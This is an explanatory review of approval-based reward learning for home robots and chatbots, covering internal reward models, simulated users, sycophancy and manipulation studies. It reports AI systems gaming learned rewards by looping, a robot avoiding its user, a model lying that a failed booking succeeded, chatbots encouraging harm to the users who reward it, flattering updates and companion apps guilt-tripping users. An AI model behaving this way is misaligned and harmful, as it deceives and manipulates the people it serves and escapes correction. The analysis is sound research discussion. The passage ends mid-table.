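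### Simulated users with simulated feelings

Some researchers replace real users with ones simulated by a language model. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave each simulated user a personality, a problem and a hidden wish. After every reply from the chatbot, the simulator updated the user's emotion score on a scale of 0 to 100. The chatbot's reward was the final score divided by 100.

They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 500 such scenarios. Its average emotion score on new scenarios rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of the best commercial model they tested. Its maths score fell slightly, from 77.8 to 76.6, and its instruction-following score from 70.4 to 68.6, while coding improved a little. The model also began praising users much more often, which is unsurprising given that in 66 of the 500 scenarios the simulated user wanted to hear that they were not at fault.

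The same language model played the users in training and in the main test, so the result shows that the chatbot learned to please this simulator. Wang and colleagues report no trial with people. They also tried a more reserved simulator, which expressed less of its feelings and accepted fewer of the chatbot's attempts to help. Training with it produced a worse chatbot, which scored 66.4 with the ordinary simulator and also did worse than the original chatbot with the reserved one. The researchers think the reserved simulator gave the model too little feedback to learn from. A robot would have the same difficulty with Ana when she frowns silently at her bills.

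Simulation can show how the same user would react to different replies at the same moment. This is impossible with a real person, since a robot that tells Ana a joke never learns how she would have reacted to silence. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) simulates the user's next emotion after several alternative replies to the same message and scores it as +1, 0 or −1. It then rewards each reply according to how it compares with the others. If the user would have been cheerful whatever the chatbot said, no reply earns an advantage.

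Whether such training helps real people depends on how realistic the simulated users are. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people carry out 165 customer-service tasks with a chatbot and compared them with 31 simulators. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for similarity to human users, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The simulated users were too cooperative, seldom showed realistic frustration and rated the chatbot more favourably than people did. In a similar comparison, *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found polite expressions in 39.2% of simulated users' messages but only 19.9% of real users'.

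In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) tested whether user simulators react to the same things as real users. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of replies that challenged their opinion and 8.2% of replies that endorsed it. One GPT-based simulator pushed back after 27.1% of each kind. Its reaction depended much more on whether the chatbot was right, and it sometimes argued against the opinion it was supposed to hold. A chatbot trained on its reactions could learn to be accurate, but not how to disagree with people without annoying them. Three of the other simulators Huang tried came closer to real users, so researchers need to check each one.

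*UserRL* (2025) reports that models trained with simulated users also did better with real ones in some evaluations. But even with real people, *Echo-N1* (2025) points out, the kind of support they say they prefer may differ from what they need at the time, so a reward based only on their own assessment will sometimes reinforce the wrong reply.

### What a talking robot could use

Spoken corrections are the most promising part of this work for a robot. If Ana says "I asked for the total, not the whole list", a robot that runs on a language model could apply Kleine Buening's comparison to its own last sentence, without having to interpret her facial expression or guess which recent action she meant. The method could extend to movements only if the robot's policy took her complaint as an input and gave a probability for each action.

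The drift penalty should also carry over, because it works with any policy that starts out reasonable. With it, Tega would have moved far from its starting policy only for a large expected gain in reward. But as the farewells show, the penalty would not stop a robot from overusing something it was always allowed to do.

The amount of data is much harder to reproduce. Han's reward model learned from 100,000 hearts. At one heart per thousand messages, collecting that many takes about 100 million messages. A kitchen robot that spoke to Ana 100 times a day would need more than 2,700 years. Jaques and colleagues had 45,179 exchanges left after filtering, which were apparently too few, and even that many would take the robot 15 months to collect. Kleine Buening's method adapted to one user's style within about 50 exchanges, but that user was simulated and had clear, consistent preferences.

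The obvious solution is to combine data from many homes and then adapt the robot to each person. Jin and colleagues found that training on 1,268 users worked better than training on a similar amount of data from only 10. But combining data from many homes makes consent more difficult. WildChat's contributors shared their conversations in exchange for free access to a chatbot. A robot's microphone also records visitors and children who never agreed to share theirs, and it might record Ana reading her account number aloud. Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency and consent even for text, and warn that users could deliberately steer a model that learns from them towards unsafe behaviour.

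Bodily signals could make up for some of the missing data, since a person reacts more often than they speak. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tested this by recording 59 online workers' mouse movements and estimating their gaze from webcam video while they read a chatbot's answers to 1,336 questions. A reward model that used only the text correctly predicted people's preferences 55% of the time, and adding the signals raised this to 64%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the signals added 9 percentage points of accuracy and the text only 5.

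The same benefit would be harder for a robot to get, because the workers' screen showed little except the answers, while Ana has a whole kitchen to look at.

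## Keeping learned behaviour when the person is gone

The kitchen robot learns from Ana's words and expressions, but it gets neither when she is away. Suppose she teaches it to clear the table after supper, mainly by saying "good", and then goes away for two weeks. If the robot keeps learning without her rewards, it may have stopped clearing the table by the time she gets back.

*Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) reproduces this problem in a small simulated world. In its solution, the agent learns to predict its caregiver's rewards, then rewards itself with those predictions when the caregiver is absent.

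### Why the agent gives up

The agent lives on a 5-by-5 grid with a green square and three obstacles. At each step it can turn by 90 degrees or move forward one square. Each forward move carries a penalty of 0.045. The only reward is 0.4, which a simulated caregiver gives when the agent reaches the green square. An episode lasts 20 steps, and the program rearranges the grid each time the agent reaches the square.

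Suppose the green square is six forward moves away. With a discount factor of 0.99, discounting makes little difference over so few steps, so the totals are roughly

with the caregiver: 0.4 − 6 × 0.045 = 0.13

without the caregiver: 0 − 6 × 0.045 = −0.27

Turning on the spot is free, so an agent without a caregiver does best if it never moves forward.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the agent with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common method that directly adjusts the probability of each action. If the caregiver stayed, the agent's performance rose close to the best possible. If the caregiver left after 6,000 episodes, halfway through training, performance quickly fell to zero. The algorithm was working correctly, because giving up was the best policy for the rewards that remained.

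A designer could prevent this by switching off learning whenever Ana leaves. The robot would then keep clearing the table as it did on her last evening at home. The researchers who trained the robot dog AIBO took a milder approach and made it learn more slowly when it received no feedback. But a robot that has stopped learning can't adapt if somebody moves the table or buys new plates.

### A stored copy of the caregiver's rewards

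Rong and Kleiman-Weiner instead gave the agent an internal social reward (ISR) model, a neural network that predicts the caregiver's reward from the current state and the agent's action. While the caregiver was present, the agent stored the rewards it received, and the program trained the network to minimise the squared difference between its predictions and those rewards. Most steps bring no reward from the caregiver, so a network that always predicted zero would usually be right. The program therefore balanced the training examples to include enough of the rare positive rewards.

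The agent then tries to maximise the discounted sum of this utility:

U = Rₑ + P × Rₛ + (1 − P) × Rᵢ

Rₑ is the reward from the environment, here only a penalty for moving. Rₛ is the caregiver's reward and Rᵢ is the ISR model's prediction. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when absent, so the agent always receives exactly one of the two social rewards.

If the model correctly predicts 0.4 for reaching the green square, the six-move trip is worth 0.13 whether or not the caregiver is there. If it predicts only 0.2, the trip loses 0.07 and the agent gives up. Longer trips require a more accurate model:

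| Forward moves | Total with the caregiver | Total with no social reward | Prediction needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.13 | −0.27 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.04 | −0.36 | 0.36 |

A model that underestimates approval would therefore make the robot drop the tasks that take the most effort first. It might still put away a cup after it had stopped clearing the whole table.

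### What the agents did without a caregiver

In the first experiment, the agent with an ISR model kept reaching the green square after the caregiver left. Over ten runs, it did so as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

The second experiment tested whether the agent could learn something new from its own predictions. The caregiver trained it for 6,000 episodes on grids with one obstacle, then left. The agent spent another 6,000 episodes on grids with five obstacles, rewarded only by the ISR model. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compared it with a "frozen" agent, which stopped learning when the caregiver left, and an "oracle", which received the caregiver's real rewards on the new grids. They scored all three by how much reward the caregiver would have given them on 100 new episodes.

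The agent with the ISR model did significantly better than the frozen one (p < 0.05) and did not differ significantly from the oracle (p = 0.32). The result was similar on several hand-designed layouts with five obstacles, except for one on which all the agents did about as well as possible. With only ten runs, the test could have missed a small gap between the ISR model and the oracle. The comparison with the frozen agent is more important, because it shows that the ISR model has a benefit that switching off learning doesn't.

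Rong and Kleiman-Weiner explain that the ISR model's task is easier than the policy's. The policy has to find a whole sequence of moves to get round five obstacles, while the model only has to recognise the step that ends on the green square. That step looks much the same however many obstacles there are.

In the third experiment, the ISR model was trained on a twelfth of the data. After the caregiver left, the agent collected more and more internal reward but reached the green square less often. It had learned to walk in loops that the model mistakenly rewarded.

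A small error is enough to cause this. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 0.3 for stepping onto an ordinary square. The agent can step off the square, turn round, step back on and turn round again. These two moves and four turns take 0.09 off the reward, leaving 0.21 for six steps. A six-move trip to the green square earns only 0.13. A caregiver who was present would stop giving the reward or never give it, but an absent one can't correct the model.

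Each doubling of the number of stored rewards reduced the model's average squared error to about a tenth. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner use this to suggest that a learner is ready for independence when one more reward from the caregiver would improve the model too little to be worth giving. They point out that the learner can hardly judge this, since it doesn't know what situations it will face. For a home robot, the designer would have to decide how long Ana should keep giving feedback.

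In the last experiment, the caregiver rewarded the agent for helping a second, green player reach the green square. A boulder blocked the player's way, and the agent could pick it up and put it down elsewhere. The agent received its reward when the player arrived. After the caregiver left at 2,400 episodes, the agent without an ISR model stopped helping, while the one with a model kept helping on new grids. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare this to the "warm glow" people feel when they act generously.

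The experiment does not fully support the comparison. The green player was a simple program that followed any open path to its goal, and the ISR model learned only that the green player's arrival there brought a reward. If the caregiver had rewarded the agent for trapping the green player, the same method should have preserved that behaviour too.

### From the grid to the kitchen

The simulated caregiver's reward was always 0.4 for success and 0 for anything else. Ana's reactions are much noisier, but noise alone needn't stop an ISR model from working, because a network trained on squared error learns the average reward for each kind of situation. With the earlier invented figures for Ana's smiles, a good action earned 0.0625 on average. Given enough examples, the model would give that reward after every good action, and a consistent reward is easier to learn from than her actual smiles.

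But averaging doesn't remove consistent errors. If Ana often smiles politely at jokes she doesn't want, the model will learn to reward those jokes. The average is also small, so if the robot's penalty for the energy or time a good action takes is more than 0.0625, the robot will do nothing while she is away.

The simulated agent also had far more practice than a home robot could get. Its 6,000 episodes with the caregiver contained 120,000 steps, which would take the kitchen robot more than three years at 100 actions a day.

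Another assumption is that the agent always knows whether its caregiver is present. Ana could be asleep, on the phone or in the next room with the door open. If the robot counts her as present whenever she is at home, every action she doesn't notice earns zero, and it gradually unlearns what she taught it. If it counts her as absent whenever she doesn't react, it replaces her silence with predicted approval. In the opening example, the robot had learned during a holiday week that jokes earned 0.5. It could keep giving itself that reward while Ana sat in front of it and ignored every joke.

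The agent on the grid could not affect whether the caregiver was there, but a robot with wheels can leave the room. If its stored model of Ana's approval gives more reward than Ana does, the robot will receive more reward when she is away and so has a reason to avoid her. Updating the model whenever she reacts would reduce this incentive, provided the robot stays near her long enough to observe her reactions.

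The small grids also made success easy to recognise. For a robot that keeps people company, recognising success is often harder than planning how to achieve it. Telling a joke takes no planning, but predicting whether Ana will enjoy it requires knowing her mood, what she is doing and whether she has heard it before. An ISR model for the kitchen would need to learn to make that prediction, which is the hard part of the task, whereas recognising success was the easy part on the grid.

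The experiments used no physical robot or human caregiver, and none of the other work discussed here has tested an ISR model with either. The closest method that researchers have used on physical robots is TAMER, but it uses its predictions only to choose the next action, whereas Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent learns new behaviour by treating its predictions as rewards. A useful first test would be to have people train a robot for several weeks, leave it alone in a rearranged room, and, when they return, compare it with a robot that had stopped learning.

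### Does praise teach the means or the end?

In the boulder experiment, the caregiver waited for the green player to arrive before rewarding the helper. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that a person would more naturally praise the helper as soon as it had moved the boulder, when its part was done. But an agent trained that way would learn that moving boulders is the goal. To avoid this, they say, the agent would have to work out whether the caregiver approves of an action for its own sake or for what it makes possible. They leave this problem for future work.

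Suppose Ana's father uses a walking frame, and she says "good" when the robot picks up a shoe that is blocking the hall. If the robot learns that she values a clear hall, it will also move a bag or a folded rug. But if it learns that she values the act of picking up shoes, it may put the shoe back so it can pick it up again.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple example in which an agent performs badly because its reward function slightly confuses what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means. Suppose the ISR model correctly gives 0.4 each time Ana's father gets through the hall, but also gives 0.02 for each shoe moved, which is only a means to that end. Four trips a day earn 1.6. Moving a shoe every minute for 16 hours earns 19.2, so the robot will spend the day moving shoes. The small error dominates because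 the robot can move shoes far more often than Ana's father goes through the hall.

*On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026), a review of how people and animals come to find things rewarding, uses a test from psychology that shows whether an animal wants something as a means or as an end. In an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The researchers then made the sugar unappealing by pairing it with a chemical that caused sickness. If the rats had wanted the cue only because it meant sugar, they should have lost interest in the cue. They still pressed a lever to see it, so the cue had become an end.

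Researchers could run a similar test with the boulder by removing the green player's goal, so that clearing the path no longer helped anyone, and seeing whether the agent still moved the boulder. In the hall, the robot's designer could leave a shoe in a corner where nobody walks. Ana would probably say nothing when the robot moved that shoe, and a robot that treats praise as a message could learn from her silence to tell a shoe that is in someone's way from one that isn't.

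Treating a means as an end can also be useful. Rigoli suggests that it may have evolved because planning every action from its final consequences is too much work, as it is in chess. Someone who values money for its own sake doesn't have to work out each time what it will buy. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner similarly argue that a learner with limited ability to plan benefits from adopting goals that earlier generations found useful. A robot couldn't plan every arm movement from a general wish for Ana's father to be safe, so it would need some intermediate goals and a way to drop them when they no longer served their purpose.

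### The same idea in language models

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare the ISR model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to make chatbots more helpful and less harmful. In RLHF, human raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer the raters would prefer. The reward model then replaces the raters while the chatbot learns. In both cases, a network learns to predict people's approval and then provides rewards when those people aren't there.

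One difference is that comparisons determine only the gaps between rewards. A common formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Adding 5 to both rewards doesn't change this probability. That is harmless for a chatbot that has to give exactly one answer to each question. But the agent on the grid has to decide whether reaching the green square is worth 0.27 in movement penalties, which depends on the size of the reward. A robot that had learned only from comparisons might carry on for ever because every step seemed to earn 5. To prevent this, the raters would also have to compare each action with doing nothing.

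RLHF can also continue after the first batch of ratings. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), one advantage of RLHF is that developers can refine the reward function as the agent's behaviour changes. In Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments, the caregiver left permanently. If the caregiver had come back occasionally, the agent that walked in loops could have received zeros for looping and corrected its model.

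More data will not solve the problem if the approval is a poor guide. Han and colleagues' reward model was trained on a million examples, and the Meta assistant trained with it still learned to say goodbye too often. The ISR model on the grid could improve with more data because the caregiver never rewarded the wrong behaviour.

It is also unclear what an agent trained on such a model ends up pursuing. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that if people sometimes reward a system because of false beliefs, it could learn to be as convincing as possible. It could even learn to target the feedback mechanism itself, for example the number a supervisor records. The small agent on the grid could not tamper with its ISR model. A more capable robot that wanted a high output from the model could behave very differently from one that wanted the table clear, even if the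 two looked the same during training.

### Is a predicted reward a value?

Rigoli defines an end as any outcome to which an agent's reward function assigns a nonzero value for its own sake. The ISR model makes reaching the green square such an outcome, so the agent has acquired a value in this minimal sense. It pursues the goal without supervision and finds new ways to reach it.

Ryan and Deci's theory sets a higher standard for internalisation. Its four stages are external regulation (acting for rewards or to avoid punishment), introjection (acting for pride or to avoid guilt), identification (acting because the activity seems important) and integration (the activity also fits the person's other values and sense of self). The agent with an ISR model is closest to introjection, since it acts to gain an internal substitute for someone else's approval. It doesn't represent why the caregiver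 wanted it to reach the square, and it can't check whether that goal conflicts with another one.

In *Impact of Parental Discipline Methods on the Child's Internalization of Values* (1994), the developmental psychologists Joan Grusec and Jacqueline Goodnow described two steps: a child has to understand the parent's message correctly and then accept it. Acceptance depends partly on whether the child thinks the parent's response was fair and whether the value feels like the child's own. The ISR model covers only the first step, since the agent automatically adopts any accurate prediction.

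This makes it easy to teach the agent bad behaviour as well as good. A visiting child who laughs whenever the robot frightens the cat would be training the same model as Ana. A robot with an acceptance step could check new rewards against other things it had learned to value. But it might then also reject a correction from Ana, so the designer would have to decide whose feedback it could reject.

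People also acquire values without receiving any reward. Rigoli discusses a study in which children aged three to five received a plastic disc for correct answers. The discs affected their performance only after they had watched other children receive them. Rigoli thinks the children adopted what seemed to be their peers' goal, and considers the study the best evidence so far for this kind of learning, though few such studies exist. A robot with only an ISR model would learn nothing from watching Ana set aside her best cups unless someone rewarded it.

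Rigoli's review also shows that learned rewards don't always last. In laboratory experiments, a cue that once came before food gradually stops motivating an animal if the food never follows. The usual formula for this kind of learning has the same form as TAMER's. With a learning rate of 0.1, a value of 1 drops to 0.35 after ten trials without reward. The ISR model avoids this only because its training stops when the caregiver leaves. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulation therefore shows that a stored prediction can preserve behaviour, but it doesn't explain why a person's values would survive years without reinforcement. Rigoli does cite evidence that people acquire most of their ethical values when they are young and largely keep them as adults. How abstract values such as generosity first become rewarding is still an open question.

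*Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* reports four online experiments with 1,500 adults in the United States. For some participants, another person's good mental states predicted that the participant would win money. For others, the relationship was reversed. The first group later reported more empathy for that person in new situations. The values participants had learned to attach to the person's mental states also influenced how generously they behaved.

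These results suggest that people can learn to value someone's happiness itself, not only a familiar sign of it such as a smile. For a robot, this would mean giving the ISR model an estimate of how Ana feels as well as an image of her face. The model might then recognise that she is happy even when she isn't smiling. But the participants were adults who presumably already had empathy, and the experiments measured empathy by asking them about it. The method also doesn't restrict what is learned, so a robot that was regularly rewarded when Ana was upset could learn to value her being upset instead.

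### Approval as a human drive

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes offers a different explanation for why people behave well when nobody is watching. Byrnes proposes that the human brain has an innate drive, "Approval Reward", that makes people feel good when someone they are interacting with seems pleased with them, and bad when that person seems displeased. The reaction generalises to situations where the other person is absent but easy to imagine. For example, someone who tidies an empty kitchen may feel a little pride because a friend would approve.

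This resembles an ISR model, since both supply an absent person's approval. But Byrnes argues that ordinary reinforcement learning wouldn't produce the same result. If a designer secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed a rule, Byrnes expects the robot to start wanting to be noticed following the rule. It would take no pride in following the rule and have no reason to do so unobserved. The human drive differs, in this account, because it responds to a person's thoughts and plans as well as their behaviour, so people can feel ashamed of merely wanting to do something.

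An ISR model partly addresses the objection about the button, because it scores every action whether or not anyone sees it, but it still learns only from what the caregiver noticed. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes points out that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying. If Ana scolds the robot for breaking a cup but never finds the pieces it hides behind the fridge, an accurate model of her reactions will predict no penalty for hiding them.

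The biological part of the theory is still a hypothesis. Byrnes attributes the drive to groups of cells in the hypothalamus, but says researchers have not worked out all the details. Psychologists also disagree about how much of people's concern for rules is innate. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes mental mechanisms for acquiring, following and enforcing rules. Cecilia Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, disputes that people genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for rules and argues for a cultural explanation. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have passed on norms by acting as reinforcement since early in human history. That would be compatible with a general drive for approval, even if people have no special mechanism for rules.

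People also disagree about whether AI systems have such a drive or should be given one. Byrnes notes that large language models behave in some ways as if they had it, because they learned to imitate people. Optimists find this reassuring, while pessimists expect the behaviour to break down as the models become more powerful. Byrnes doesn't take a side on this, but he says agents that learn mainly by reinforcement will lack the drive unless programmers add it deliberately, which nobody yet knows how to do.

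Several readers of the essay questioned whether adding the drive would be safe. One worried that an AI could modify its internal source of approval or find ways to fool people. Byrnes replied that he had strong concerns of his own about whether the drive would work in a highly capable AI. Another reader said they had manipulated their own sense of approval by replacing the imagined person who judged them with a fictional character, and had then begun to feel proud of acting selfishly. This is only one person's account, but an ISR model would share the weakness, since changing whose approval it predicts would change the robot's behaviour.

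He examined those concerns in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), partly as an argument between an optimist and a pessimist. The pessimist says that people are honest because there is always some chance of being found out, so a system powerful enough to rule out that chance would have no reason to be honest. The optimist replies that people also take pride in honesty, and care about it even when nobody would mind a lie. Byrnes concludes that this pride and care can probably survive a large imbalance of power, but only under certain conditions. He also suspects that an AI trained on a particular person's approval would learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because that person's reaction depends on how honest the AI seems.

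The same essay describes a dilemma that applies directly to the ISR model. A system that keeps updating its sense of good and bad from new feedback will eventually meet situations in which the feedback no longer matches what people intended, but if it stops updating, its old judgements may lose their meaning as the world and the system's understanding of it change. Byrnes finds both options unattractive but leans towards continued updating, which he says happens in people.

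Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent took the second option, which worked because the green square remained the goal. In the kitchen, Ana might come back from her sister's and start leaving her papers on the table overnight. A robot that had stopped updating its model would clear them away every evening and reward itself for doing so. If it resumed learning from her reactions, she could teach it to leave the papers alone, but polite smiles could mislead it again.

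## When a robot learns to please instead of help

Ana's polite smiles would mislead the kitchen robot by accident. But a robot rewarded for smiles also has an incentive to get them in ways that don't help her. Two writers on AI argued about this problem in the 2000s, though they were thinking of much more powerful machines.

### Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's objection

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted future machines to love people. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), he proposed that simple machines should learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this learned recogniser, in effect a decoder, permanently into more intelligent machines, and its output would be their basic reward. Hibbard preferred this to fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics,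 because rules are ambiguous and a very intelligent machine could look for loopholes.

Hibbard warned that a machine that maximised average happiness might gain from the deaths of unhappy people. He also warned that a machine motivated to seek company might force itself on someone who wanted to be alone, so he suggested rewarding it when people wanted to be with it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who studies the risks of advanced AI, raised a different problem in the 2006 draft of a book chapter. He asked whether a neural network that had learned to recognise smiling people would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smiling person. If it did, a powerful enough machine might fill the galaxy with such pictures. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard called this contradictory, because the machine would have to be smart enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a drawing from a face.

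Yudkowsky replied in an email, *Two draft papers* (Yudkowsky, 2006), that the problem affects supervised learning in general. A young machine can't make microscopic smiley faces, so nobody corrects it for counting them as smiles. By the time it can, the vast number of smiley faces far outweighs its makers' frowns.

Two years later, in *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky distinguished between telling things apart and classifying them as people would want. Suppose a machine describes objects by three yes-or-no features: whether there is an upturned mouth, whether it belongs to a living person, and whether it is bigger than a coin. This gives eight kinds of object and 2⁸ = 256 ways to sort them into smiles and other things. If the training examples cover five kinds, 2³ = 8 ways of sorting still fit every example. The machine can tell all eight kinds apart, but how it will classify the other three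 depends on how the learning algorithm generalises, not on the examples alone.

Hibbard had already revised the proposal in 2004. In the new version, the machine would keep learning what human happiness looks like and be rewarded when people agreed with it. A separate process would learn how to behave and be rewarded for human happiness. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, because a machine could also manufacture things that resembled people agreeing. In his email *Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006), Hibbard disowned the permanent version but defended the revised one. He argued that people broadly agree about what a human being is, so a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify as they do.

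Hibbard treated reinforcement learning as a general framework and assumed that any algorithm good enough to produce intelligence would also learn the categories people use. Yudkowsky assumed that an algorithm could become very capable while generalising from its examples in a way nobody intended. Today's large AI models can usually tell a drawing of a smile from a real one, which partly supports Hibbard. But a robot that can tell them apart will still pursue the drawing if its decoder rewards it for doing so.

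Yudkowsky also argued that a perfect smile detector wouldn't be enough. A weak machine would seem to work well because it could get smiles only by pleasing people, but a powerful one could alter people's faces so that they smiled permanently. Hibbard later accepted a broader form of this objection. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he wrote that a machine rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction would change people to make them easier to satisfy. He considered this the real error in his proposal and the argument about smiley faces moot.

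### Three ways to collect smiles without helping

A home robot could go wrong in similar ways without any superhuman abilities. If the robot dropped a spoon and Ana laughed in exasperation, its decoder could count the laugh as approval, which would encourage the robot to drop more spoons. This mistake is realistic, because *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which people often smiled or laughed when a robot made an error.

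Ana could also be sincerely pleased but worse off. If she has quarrelled with her sister, the robot might tell her she did nothing wrong. She might then smile with relief and not ring to apologise.

Finally, the robot could change Ana or her circumstances so that she becomes easier to please. If it finds that she smiles more readily after a day without company, it could start passing on her friends' messages too late for her to join them. Her smiles in the evening would be real, and she might sincerely say that she enjoys the robot's company.

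The table gives invented results for one week with each policy. The last column is a rating from −10 to 10 by a friend who knows everything the robot did.

| Policy | Smiles the decoder counts | Times Ana is pleased | Benefit to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with the bills and is otherwise quiet | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Drops cutlery | 20 | 2 | −1 |
| Takes her side in every quarrel | 30 | 30 | −3 |
| Holds back her friends' messages | 45 | 45 | −7 |

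A robot rewarded for smiles will learn to hold back messages because this gets the most smiles, even though it helps least. A perfect decoder would remove the incentive to drop cutlery, but the robot would still hold back messages.

### The flattering update to ChatGPT

The clearest real case of an AI system becoming too eager to please comes from text chat. Researchers call this tendency to agree with or flatter users *sycophancy*. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

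The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says that this reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the problem worse. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

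This doesn't prove that the ratings caused the flattery. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI published no experiment that removed only the ratings.

The way the update passed its tests is just as relevant to robots. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive user data. If a training reward favours flattery, a trial that relies on the same kind of approval will favour it too.

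### Learning whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how far a model could go in learning to please simulated users instead of helping them. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely, on conversations that the simulated users had liked or disliked. They created four kinds of conversation in which a bad answer could earn a good rating.

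In one case, the chatbot tried to book a trip but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked for support with harmful wishes, such as taking drugs or stealing. The model learned to encourage those who rewarded encouragement. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, and versions of another model, Gemma 2, learned it too.

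The researchers then changed the therapy-style conversations so that only 2% of users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from their descriptions and gave the others appropriate advice. This strategy earns the most reward because a model that encouraged everyone would get bad ratings from the other 98%.

Two remedies worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety training, up to 75% of the data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, making the model look safer than it was. The researchers also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of travelling, which was harder to detect.

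The experiment shows that training can produce a policy that is harmless to nearly everyone but harmful to a few, without anyone intending it. It can't establish how often a commercial chatbot would learn to manipulate people, because the simulated users were much easier to exploit than most people and the researchers had designed the situations to reward bad behaviour.

### Why people reward flattery

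In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how flattery affects people. They first compared 11 language models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often. In a set of online posts where readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models still endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases.

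In one experiment, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Half used a version that took their side, as Ana's robot does in the table. They ended up 25% more convinced that they were right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, than people who used the less agreeable version. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more. In the study's preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people rated its answers about 9% higher for quality.

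This is strong evidence that ratings can reward advice that may harm the rater. The experiment measured what people intended to do and didn't check whether they later apologised. Some people were probably right not to apologise, since nobody heard the other side of these quarrels. The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which people imagined being in disputes where outside readers had judged them to be in the wrong.

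Changing the chatbot's tone is unlikely to solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery had about the same effect in a warm style as in a neutral, machine-like one. Warmth may still make flattery harder to recognise. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), 877 people rated conversations with chatbots, and those they found more sycophantic also tended to seem more empathetic. A designer who selects for perceived empathy could therefore end up with a more flattering chatbot.

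### Companions that hold on to users

Some companion apps try to keep people talking when they want to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 200 farewells to each of six apps. Five of the apps responded manipulatively 37.4% of the time on average, for example by making the user feel guilty or hinting that they would miss something if they left. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did, which shows that a companion app can work without these tactics. The audit doesn't show whether developers wrote the tactics into the other apps or the models picked them up in training.

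In an experiment with 1,161 people, the researchers tested such tactics after a 15-minute conversation with a chatbot. When the chatbot politely said goodbye, people stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.60 messages. Curiosity and anger explained some of the extra engagement, but enjoyment did not. In a sample of the conversations that continued after a manipulative farewell, 75% of people repeated that they wanted to leave.

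All of this would count as success for a robot rewarded for time spent with people. Rewarding approval can also cause the opposite mistake, as when Meta's assistant said goodbye needlessly.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer study. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a chatbot that ranged from cold and formal to very friendly and relationship-seeking. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones on scales from 0 to 100.

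| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
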